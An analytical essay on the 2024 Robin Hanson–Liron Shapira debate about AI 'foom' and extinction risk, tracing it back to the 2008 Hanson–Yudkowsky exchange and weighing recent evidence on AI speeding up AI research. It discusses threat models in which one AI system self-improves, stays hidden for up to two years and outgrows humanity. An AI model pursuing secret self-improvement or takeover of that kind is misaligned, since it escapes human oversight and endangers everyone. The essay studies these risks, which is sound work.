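# Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira's 2024 debate on AI foom and extinction risk

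## The 2024 debate and the 2008 exchange it continued

On 8 July 2024 the podcast *Doom Debates* released a 129-minute debate between its host, Liron Shapira, and the economist Robin Hanson about whether artificial intelligence could soon wipe out humanity. In the notes to the episode, *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), Shapira put his own P(doom) on the order of 50% and Hanson's below 1%. P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

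Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and previously spent nine years as an AI researcher. Shapira is an investor and entrepreneur. In *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us” Arguments*, interviewer Donal O'Doherty also introduced him as a rationalist, which roughly means a member of the online community that grew up around the forum LessWrong. Shapira hosted the debate but was not neutral on its subject, since he volunteers with the campaign group PauseAI and says his show's mission is to raise awareness of "imminent extinction from AGI".

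AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do about the full range of human mental work. A superintelligence would be much better than the best humans at virtually all of it. Shapira opened by saying that people are close to building a superintelligence but not close to knowing how to align it, which means making its goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity want. Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, as Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, so his low number is best read as a forecast about sudden catastrophe in the near term.

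Much of the argument was sixteen years old.

### Yudkowsky's claim

In 2008 Hanson shared the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a small research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Late that year the two argued at length in their posts about what they called "foom," in which one AI system goes very quickly from weak to far more capable than everything else, in the classic version by improving itself. MIRI later published the posts as a book of about 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

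Yudkowsky expected the rise to be fast, by which he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He also expected it to be local, with one system pulling ahead while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was, and to be driven by the AI's work on its own design. The system could eventually be able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He noted that Hanson, unlike most critics, objected to the locality rather than the speed.

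The speed of a foom turned out to be negotiable. By 11 December, Yudkowsky was writing that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

The case for expecting any of this rested on what Yudkowsky called optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Almost no random arrangement of a car's parts would carry a passenger anywhere, so a process that reliably produces cars is optimizing a great deal. Natural selection optimizes slowly and human minds do it faster, but in both cases the products barely change the process that made them. Cats did not change how evolution works, and scientists build on earlier discoveries with brains laid out like those of the first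 farmers. An AI that invented a better way to store memories, however, could install it in itself and use the improved memory in its next research.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, *y = mt*. If the owner reinvests it, the growth rate depends on the amount already accumulated, *dy/dt = my*, so the total grows exponentially, *y = e^(mt)*. He did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations, but he used them to argue against extending past trends into a future with a new feedback loop. The feedback could also be too weak to sustain growth. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron yields an average of 0.9994 new ones, but grows exponentially if the average is 1.0006. He similarly expected an AI's progress to be flat below some threshold and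 explosive above it.

The obvious worry is that returns diminish as minds improve. Yudkowsky argued from human ancestry that better minds did not get steeply harder to find, at least up to the human level. Under roughly constant selection pressure, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. Hanson wrote that he had yet to comprehend this argument. It leaves open what happens above the human level, where Yudkowsky relied on the many visible flaws in human thinking that a designer could fix.

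### The three levels

The three-level scheme that people associate with Yudkowsky is Hanson's summary of his views. The top level is the dominant optimization process of an age: natural selection, then human brains with culture, then perhaps full AGI. The middle level consists of improvements to how such a process works, such as cells and sex in biology, or writing and science among humans. The bottom level consists of particular inventions that make other inventions possible. Hanson read Yudkowsky as implying that changes nearer the top should speed up growth the most. Yudkowsky protested that he felt "a bit overinterpreted". Shapira still used the list in the 2024 debate, with culture moved down to the middle level, and Hanson rejected the distinction.

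In 2008 Hanson had tested the scheme against history. The three big accelerations he recognized, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, raised growth rates by similar factors, though the first should have had a far larger effect than the others if the levels governed growth. Writing did appear at about the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky answered that he cared about how quickly designs and knowledge improve, which population and output measure poorly, and that it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions. That reply protects the theory from Hanson's data but leaves little in it that anyone could check. Hanson raised this problem, saying he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect the theory to.

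### Hanson's replies

Hanson had opened the autumn exchange with a thought experiment about a firm named UberTool, which tells investors that it has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. The firm plans to sell almost nothing, keep its advances to itself, and use each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to believe that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that tools have always helped to make better tools, but that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

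Hanson then offered Douglas Engelbart's group as a real case that closely matched UberTool. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could make teams better at building computer tools, and in 1968 his group showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the example failed because Engelbart's tools did not make the people improving them any smarter.

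The dispute then moved to what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, the basic design by which a mind learns and reasons, and that architecture comes from deep insights. Hanson thought content mattered more, meaning the large stock of knowledge and refined skills that a mind holds. He admired Cyc, a decades-long project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, because its founder had concluded that AIs learn slowly when they know little. In a later post, Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that a city works well because many details are right, so nobody expects a genius to discover the theory of cities and build one better than New York overnight.

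In his other main reply, about sharing, Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when a few design choices are crucial or when a prize goes to whoever grabs it first. It narrows when information leaks, competitors use common standards, or they need to buy inputs from one another. The ancestor of all life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, while the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, which Hanson credited mainly to information leaking more. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would trade much of what they learned, because their designs differed too much. He argued that even two AIs of the same design would hold their thoughts "in a different language" if each formed its own concept of an apple.

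By December Hanson was complaining that he could not find the core of the argument. He estimated that a system going from unimportant to world-conquering within a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky called that a misreading and described a slower process, in which a system would take some years to reach the critical point, gain perhaps a hundredfold to a millionfold between there and advanced nanotechnology, and then grow further. Hanson later wrote in *Foom Debate, Again* that the three past accelerations give a "useful if weak" guide, and that they suggest such events are very rare, come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and have spread their gains more equally each time.

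Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Hanson wrote about the subject again in 2014, objecting that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* assumed a local intelligence explosion without arguing for one, as Dai and Crowley note in an overview also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

### How the positions had aged

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from about mid-2023, is the most thorough attempt to score the 2008 exchange. The reviewer searched the book for predictions that now had strong evidence for or against them, and asked whether events would have surprised a reader of Yudkowsky or a reader of Hanson more in each case.

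| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer emulations of scanned brains? | AI | Emulations, by a little | Yudkowsky, but only slightly, since both men gave wide ranges |
| Can AIs easily pass on what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do advances in one AI project help the others? | Seldom | Yes | Hanson |
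| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does the right architecture make human content unimportant? | Yes | No | Too unclear to call |
| Will simple architectures generalize widely? | Yes, by his later account | No, by Yudkowsky's account | Neither man clearly predicted it |

Overall the reviewer put Hanson a little ahead, and could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for him.

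The verdict on computing power is the firmest of these. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. But between 2012 and 2020, the computation used in large training runs doubled about every six months. By one commenter's comparison, algorithms became 44 times more efficient over those years, while computation per run grew more than ten-thousandfold. Another commenter objected that the real bottleneck was researchers' ideas, and that people in 2008 would have gotten far on their old machines if they had had the key papers. That may be true, but Yudkowsky's picture of a cheap AI in a basement still fits the history badly.

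The verdict on sharing designs deserves more trust than the verdict on sharing knowledge between trained models. The field did converge on neural networks, above all the transformer, so an improvement found in one laboratory often helps the rest, much as Hanson expected. The evidence on sharing knowledge seems mixed rather than clearly in Hanson's favor. The reviewer pointed out that engineers can reuse one network's internal representations in another, and can even average the numerical weights of two related image models and get a sensible result. Several readers disputed this verdict, saying that developers mostly train each large language model from scratch and that averaging works only between models with a common starting point and early training.

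The evidence on content was mixed. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying human games, and Yudkowsky cited it as support for his view. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. GPT-4, a far more general system, learned from a large share of everything humans have written, which fits Hanson's view better. But his enthusiasm for Cyc also counts against him here. One commenter took it as a sign that Hanson expected engineers to build many skills separately, in which case a single simple network that learns from text should have astonished him.

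Yudkowsky made that point himself in a later conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo. He conceded that his 2008 picture had been wrong, because systems like GPT-3 had simpler designs than he expected and "generalized more than I was arguing to Robin". He meant that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own had been, so he was also claiming to have won the argument. The reviewer searched the book for the argument Yudkowsky remembered making, that humans have no special brain region for designing cars, and could not find it. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky granted that many recent results had come from spending heavily on computation, but he blamed this on the researchers' limits rather than on anything basic in computer science.

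Another retrospective, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, judged Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008 because machine learning had advanced much faster than the brain emulation he had bet on. It treated the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as the new leading advocate of gradual change. Hanson has also published his own assessment, "Foom Update". None of these assessments settles whether foom will happen. The LessWrong reviewer graded only incidental predictions, which could come true or fail before any superintelligence exists.

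### Shapira's sequel

Shapira wanted the 2024 debate to be the authoritative follow-up to the 2008 exchange, and possibly the end of it, since he believed Yudkowsky had given up on debating Hanson again. He had already written the essay "Contra Hanson on AI Risk", and said he read nearly everything Hanson had written on AI doom. Three days before the debate came out, he released a rehearsal, *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* (2024), which returned to topics from the 2008 exchange: architecture versus content, Cyc, foom, extrapolation from past trends, and Yudkowsky's claim about levels. He also practised stating Hanson's views as Hanson would, known as an ideological Turing test, but admitted afterwards that this had not fully prepared him for Hanson's actual answers.

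According to Shapira's published timestamps, the segment on foom, the debate's nominal subject, began only after 76 minutes and lasted about twelve. Timelines and economic growth filled most of the time before that. Listeners generally thought it a good debate, but some complained that it seemed more like an interview, with Shapira asking many questions and pressing Hanson less hard than he does other guests. Shapira accepted part of the criticism, explaining that Hanson's beliefs support one another in such a complicated way that he first had to find out what he was arguing against. The debate is therefore a better guide to Hanson's views than to Shapira's. At the end of the recording, Hanson said he was still not clear which scenario Shapira feared most, and he suggested that Shapira write it up as a short essay.

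The written record also has gaps. Shapira directs most readers to lightly edited highlights that he chose himself, which cover about 30% of the conversation. When a reader complained that the full transcript had no speaker names and hardly any usable punctuation, he replaced the link with one he hoped was better. He also added commentary between the highlights, written after he had spent five hours with the recording. He estimated that his arguments on air had been about 60% as good as he could have made them with unlimited time, and he used the commentary to make better ones, which Hanson had no chance to answer during the debate.

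## Whether one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world

After the debate, Shapira listed two cruxes, or beliefs that would change a person's conclusion if they changed. One was whether a single mind in one place could become a vastly superhuman optimizer. Shapira thinks it could, because he regards intelligence as one quantity that can rise quickly to far above the human level. By his account, Hanson doesn't think any one mind has that potential, and attributes human abilities to a worldwide culture that accumulates and spreads innovations. If Hanson is right, a lone AI would have little ability to pull far ahead of the world, and most of Shapira's scenario would not happen.

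### Is intelligence one quantity?

Shapira took the idea of optimization power from Yudkowsky and judged it by breadth (how many domains a mind can act in) and depth (how well it does in each). In the debate he added his own term, "goal-completeness". A goal-complete AI can accept any goal as input and then achieve it, whereas a chess program can only try to win at chess. He argued that such an AI could improve only in the plan it produces for a given goal. He thought machines that play the real world as a strategy game could very plausibly arrive within 3 to 10 years, or 20 to 30 with luck.

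Hanson was willing to assume a machine with general goals, and asked what would follow. He agreed that our descendants will be better at reaching goals. But when Shapira described optimization power as a dimension that might shoot up within a year, Hanson asked why it was anything more than a summary of our overall capacities. GDP, for example, summarizes a country's output, but engineers can raise it only by increasing the many things that go into it. Shapira's argument depends on optimization power being a cause of other abilities, something that one laboratory could find and increase.

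Shapira cited transport as a precedent. People saw that animals could carry loads over distance, built machines to do the same, and soon far surpassed biology. Hanson replied that doubling the speed of transport does not double the economy or make the next improvement in transport much easier. Shapira then set self-improvement aside and said that continuing the growth of the brain would be enough. The precedent is good evidence that technology can go far beyond what nature produced, but poor evidence for a fast rise in one place. Well over a century separated the first steam locomotives from jet airliners, and many firms in many countries did the work.

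Benchmarks offer a partial test. The research group Epoch AI merges results from many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a score is useful because models good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, which is mild evidence for Shapira. The leading model differs by field, however. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top overall score of 166 and a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern across 206 tasks from eleven fields, with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra coming first overall but doing badly at software engineering. These gaps are small compared with the general rise in scores. But the scores could reflect either one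 underlying ability or laboratories training their models on everything at once, so they do not settle Hanson's question.

### Brain size and headroom

Shapira argues that intelligence can go much higher than the human level, and he cites human birth as evidence. Natural selection kept enlarging the human head until it barely fit through the mother's pelvis, which had to stay narrow enough for walking, and many babies died in childbirth because of the tight fit. In his later commentary he added the limits set by the length of pregnancy and infancy. He also pointed to the encephalization quotient, a measure of how large an animal's brain is for its body, on which humans rank highest. He inferred that evolution would have gone further if it could, so returns to greater intelligence must still be steep at the human level. Engineers building AI don't face these biological limits, and he expects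 vastly superhuman AI soon after the first human-level AI.

Hanson conceded that there was "enormous headroom in capacity" and hesitated only to attribute it to intelligence. He said that evolution clearly favored bigger brains but ran into limits, and that a brain twice as large in each dimension, with eight times the volume, would certainly have more capacity. He could not say how much more, and he did not think enlarging the brain was one of the most promising ways to improve a human.

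The pelvis argument shows that the benefits of a slightly larger brain outweighed the deaths it caused, but not how much cleverer it made its owner, since a gene can spread by giving its carriers a tiny edge over their rivals. That edge could also have been mainly social. Hanson cited the standard hypothesis that early humans lived in complicated groups, where clever analysis of one's strategic situation was a large advantage. Shapira's best reply, made in the commentary, was that a brain capable of clever analysis could also use it to design a better tool. That seems right, and it weakens Hanson's position somewhat, because he has accepted that evolution favored an ability that sounds quite general, despite the many deaths involved. But Shapira's forecast depends on how steeply that ability rises with brain size, which remains unknown.

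### The ape scientist

Hanson attributed human success to culture. He said that humans had had brains for half a million years, and that their sort of brain, which let culture take off, distinguished them. He therefore refused to rank culture below brains in Yudkowsky's scheme of levels.

Hanson said that apes could have done science if they had had culture. Shapira tested this by asking whether a present-day ape could become a scientist among human scientists if it grew up in a virtual-reality headset that showed it a perfect simulation of an enlightened ape culture. Hanson answered that a headset would not give it culture. By culture he means the capacity to notice what others do, work out what is worth copying, and copy it successfully, which he said apes lack.

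Hanson's explanation therefore does depend on a difference inside the individual brain. He said that a brain a quarter of the human size might have done as well if it had the right features, so he and Shapira disagree about which features mattered. The middle part of his definition, working out what is worth copying, also looks a lot like intelligence. Shapira objected afterwards that an ape able to copy physicists perfectly still could not invent the theory of relativity. Hanson's account doesn't require the first such ape to do so, because it holds that a population of good copiers would gather skills over many generations, eventually including science.

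Shapira's answer also has a difficulty. He is confident that apes with better brains would develop better culture and then exponential economic growth, so he has to explain why humans took so long to get there. He partly does, by granting that human-level brains did not foom at once and had to build supports such as culture. His forecast requires AI to skip that delay. There is decent reason to think it can, since language models start with a large share of what humans have written, but that head start comes from the culture Hanson was talking about. Shapira's example of Einstein also depends on culture. In the commentary, he presents Einstein as a one-man accumulator of optimizations, with special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915, but general relativity rests on geometry that Bernhard Riemann developed in the 1850s, and Einstein learned of it from his friend Marcel Grossmann.

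The key question for AI is whether a machine that has absorbed humanity's written knowledge still needs the society that produced it. Shapira thinks a superintelligence very likely would not have a culture, because culture helps only agents that depend on other agents.

### Diffusion in under a millisecond

During the debate, Hanson described innovation as invention plus diffusion, the spread of an invention to everywhere it is useful, and said diffusion typically matters more. Shapira argued in the commentary that if an AI had more computing power and better algorithms than all of humanity, diffusion would be one part of the AI communicating with another in under a millisecond. He said that setting diffusion time to zero in Hanson's model should therefore produce a foom, even without counting faster invention.

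The trouble is that diffusion in Hanson's sense covers two different delays. One can write the time from an idea to its full effect as

*T = t(invent) + t(share) + t(adopt)*,

where sharing means that others learn and understand the idea, and adopting means that they put it to use. Shapira's argument removes only the sharing, and only within the AI. A new battery still does nothing for the economy until somebody has built the plant, tested the product and found buyers. If an innovation takes 20 years in all and sharing accounts for 5 of them, instant sharing brings the total down to 15.

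Shapira's argument is stronger for AI research itself, where adopting an improvement often only requires copying software. Even there, a new training method has to run on physical chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Although that is very fast growth for an industry, it is very slow for a foom. One copy of a model also learns what another has discovered only through a message, a shared file or another round of training.

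A more basic problem is that Shapira's argument begins with an AI that already outclasses humanity, so it doesn't explain how a system gets that far ahead. Hanson said that small parts of the world find it hard to grow much faster than the whole, because they grow mainly by trading with the rest. Shapira answered in the commentary that the boundary of "the world" can move. Horses dropped out of the human economy when people stopped needing them for transport, and humans could drop out in the same way if an economy of machines no longer needed their work. Until then, the AI depends on chipmakers and power companies, so its growth depends partly on theirs.

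Shapira's chess example deals with the earlier stage, when a system is still catching up. He imagines someone with Hanson's views arguing in 1970 that humans play chess well because of culture, since they study books of openings and write down the lessons of their games. AlphaZero later learned to play well without centuries of human chess culture, which counts against any claim that strong performance requires a society of minds. But chess can be simulated exactly and every game ends with a clear result, so AlphaZero could run all its experiments inside the computer, which a company trying to cure a disease cannot do.

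Mathematics is much closer to chess because software can check a formal proof, and AI made extraordinary progress in mathematics in 2026. Ordinary work is less like chess. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### The evidence since "Foom Update"

On 6 May 2022 Hanson published *Foom Update*, a blog post on whether recent AI progress should change his mind. He used "foom" to mean a system rewriting itself within days or weeks, with its values shifting unpredictably as it did so. He noted that the systems of the time did "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement, and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He treated both facts as evidence against foom, but only weak evidence, since he thought advanced AI was still a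 long way off. He also acknowledged that the new systems suggested that architecture substantially influences performance.

The first fact is out of date. Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

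The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggested that this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Both explanations concern measurement, so the difference is not good evidence that Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

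METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concluded that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation is uncertain because it rests on about one year of faster growth, measured very imprecisely.

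Google DeepMind's statements are mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026, the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help was offsetting the increasing difficulty of the problems. But the article also attributes a faster release schedule to self-improvement, which is hard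 to reconcile with the October report. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

This differs somewhat from what Hanson described in 2022, because today's models help a company's staff build the next model, a separate system, with chips that other firms make. One reader of his post had already proposed calling this kind of loop "human-assisted foom". It is a real feedback loop of the sort Yudkowsky predicted, and Hanson's "basically zero" no longer describes the field. But doubling one laboratory's pace is still very far from overtaking the world's capabilities in weeks.

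Hanson's second fact has held up much better. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch index on 9 November 2026, when Epoch rated GPT-6 Astra at 169. Epoch had reported in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead was worth roughly four months of progress. By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Bogaart and colleagues noted that Fable's score was above trend, but called it "just one data point" on whether AI was speeding up AI research.

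Abilities also spread beyond the leading companies. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by some months. In Epoch's tests, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six versions that still lacked them, for about $1,000 each. Such attacks had previously taken a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

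These comparisons cover only public models. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so companies that appear tied could still be far apart. A tie between two companies is also narrower than Hanson's distributed growth, in which many firms and people speed up together. Several companies could stay level with one another while leaving almost everyone else behind. By Epoch's count, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

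### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). If all of them worked the whole time, that is about a century of agent time.

If the 10,000 agents built on one another's partial results, they had something like culture in Hanson's sense, and Shapira's claim that a superintelligence would do without it looks doubtful. But the agents all belonged to one company, worked toward one goal, and had no need to trade with anyone during those four days. No university could assemble 10,000 experts over a weekend and have them share everything they found. For foom, a society inside one firm's data centers is nearly as worrying as a single mind, so Hanson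 can be wrong about where growth will concentrate even if he is right about how the work gets done.

The events around the result favor Hanson more. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a crucial idea leaked in from outside OpenAI, much as Hanson would expect. According to Terence Tao's "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the stronger result, breakdown with no outside force acting on the fluid, on 20 November. This ended OpenAI's lead on the problem after about ten weeks.

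### A foom from outside the leading laboratories

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a case for local foom in 2025 to which most of this evidence does not apply. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he takes the human cortex as proof that such a core exists. In his account, the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm whose design has to fit in a small genome, and people used the same unmodified algorithm to live on the savannah and later to build rockets. Byrnes thinks somebody will eventually work out an algorithm of that kind and that it will need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system.

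The rise would then be abrupt. Once the new approach is clearly relevant to AGI, Byrnes estimates that reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than two calendar years. Self-improvement might shorten this further, but his argument does not depend on it. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, so the critical part will already be over. This view differs from Yudkowsky's, and Hanson's point about systems that do not improve themselves does not apply to it.

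The usual objection, associated with Paul Christiano, is that developers would use any easy source of ability early on to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, which would make the rise in ability gradual. Byrnes answers that a gradual rise needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and that he cannot see what it would be. His argument is not very strong, because nobody has built the system and its bottlenecks would be hard to see in advance. One reader objected that several rival designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that gains come mostly from scale. Another replied that the whole current approach might share a bottleneck.

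The evidence since then has been mixed for Byrnes. He expected language models to remain research aids, like programming tools, which looks much less plausible after Navier–Stokes. His example of a problem that stays unsolved despite a large prize was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped prove in November 2026. But his test for AGI was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, and models that fall short of Epoch's standard for its own staff are probably not close to passing it.

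Shapira's scenario may also be less local than he suggests. He expects the decisive research to come from people who work with toy models and publish their results openly, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups could train the resulting AI once the method is known. If the transition to superintelligence took two years, many of them would have time to copy the method. The first group would be alone only near the short end of his range, where a single training run reaches superintelligence within a week.

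## Whether growth and job data would give warning in time

The other crux Shapira listed after the debate was whether economic data could serve as a warning shot. Hanson thinks people can watch trends such as job replacement and start to worry when they speed up. Shapira thinks that will be too late, unless you count the kind of early data he could already see in 2024. Hanson expects economic growth to accelerate enormously, and disputes only that the acceleration will be sudden and local.

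### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. A growth mode is a long era of roughly steady exponential growth, and its doubling time is the time output takes to double. Nobody recorded output for most of that period, so the economist Brad De Long had inferred it from population, assuming that consumption per person stayed roughly constant. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates, for a total of 54 data points.

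Hanson combined the modes in two ways. The simpler model adds exponentials, as if an old and a new economy grew side by side without affecting each other. His preferred model uses the form *C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)*, where *x* and *y* are the old and new modes and *a* sets how abruptly the new one takes over. At *a* = 1 this is the simple sum. Higher values make the change sharper, and values near zero make it very gradual. He estimated *a* at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and at 0.094 for industry, which helped farmers as well as drawing workers away from them.

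| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model | Speed-up over the previous era, preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Unnamed mode from 1730 | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 145-fold |

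If the next speed-up resembles the earlier ones, dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simple sum gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

The preferred model also overestimated recent growth. It has industry catching up with the older mode in 2020, which by the formula implies growth of nearly 6% a year around then. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year since.

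Hanson's later forecasts are less extreme. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected that within a century or so the economy would shift, over about five years, to doubling every month or faster. In 2023 he wrote of a transition sometime in the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade, after which output might double every few months. He thought AI was the most likely cause. Without relying on the growth curves, he argued that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months, so an economy that no longer needed human workers might do much the same.

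Hanson's models are less reliable for the dates of growth transitions than for growth rates. When he refitted them using only data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, very close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the shift to industry about forty years too late. One way of dating the next transition gave 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000, while another gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

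Hanson expects the whole world to share in the acceleration because large parts of the relevant world grew together in earlier accelerations. Shapira again answered that what counts as "the world" can change, since apes did not grow along with humans. He thinks less able people share in growth because they can still do jobs with market value and because other people care about them. Neither condition is certain to hold between AIs and humans.

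### How much time the numbers leave

Output that doubles every 15 years grows about 4.7% a year. With a two-month doubling time, it doubles six times a year and grows 64-fold.

The same arithmetic applies to jobs. If AI does a share *s* of all work and that share doubles every *T*, it reaches 100% after *T* × log2(1/*s*). Starting from 1%, that takes about 6.6 doublings, which is under seven years if the share doubles yearly and about 13 months if it doubles every two months. Someone who waited until AI did 10% of all work would have a little over three years left in the first case and less than seven months in the second. Real adoption would probably slow near the end, since the hardest tasks come last, but most of the warning time would have passed by then.

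Hanson's paper includes a worked example of a transition to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks. The new growth mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous level in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. A 6% rise would turn 4.7% growth into about 5.0%, which would look like an ordinary good year. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040. World output would therefore give a late warning, so the case for relying on economic data depends on jobs and revenue.

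### Trends and mechanisms

In his 2023 essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira said he did not know when anyone was allowed to use the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases. He imagined the United States accidentally dropping a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York. To predict whether this would kill everyone on Earth, a sensible forecaster would work out the effects of the blast and of losing the region's economy. The fact that no past economic era had ended within minutes would be irrelevant. Shapira suspected that people judge whether a trend applies only after they have privately reasoned through the mechanism. He accepted the outside view as a correction for known biases, such as underestimating how long a project will take, but not as a general way to learn about the future.

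Shapira's bomb example is a good objection to justifying a P(doom) below 1% from growth modes alone, because a record of three accelerations cannot rule out a disaster of some other kind. But physicists understand bombs very well, while nobody has a tested theory of how foom would happen, so the historical record is more useful here than in his example.

Hanson apparently replied under the essay, complaining that Shapira called his rates arbitrary but gave "no other basis for estimating such rates". Shapira answered that there must be fairly simple AI designs that can plan their way to almost any outcome, and asked why the path to the first one should be long. His answer gives a reason to think such a design exists, but little evidence about when anyone will find it.

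Economists and technologists in general have a similar dispute. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the two groups as still far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the cause. Hanson does not fit neatly in either group, since he uses an economist's methods to forecast a radical break in history.

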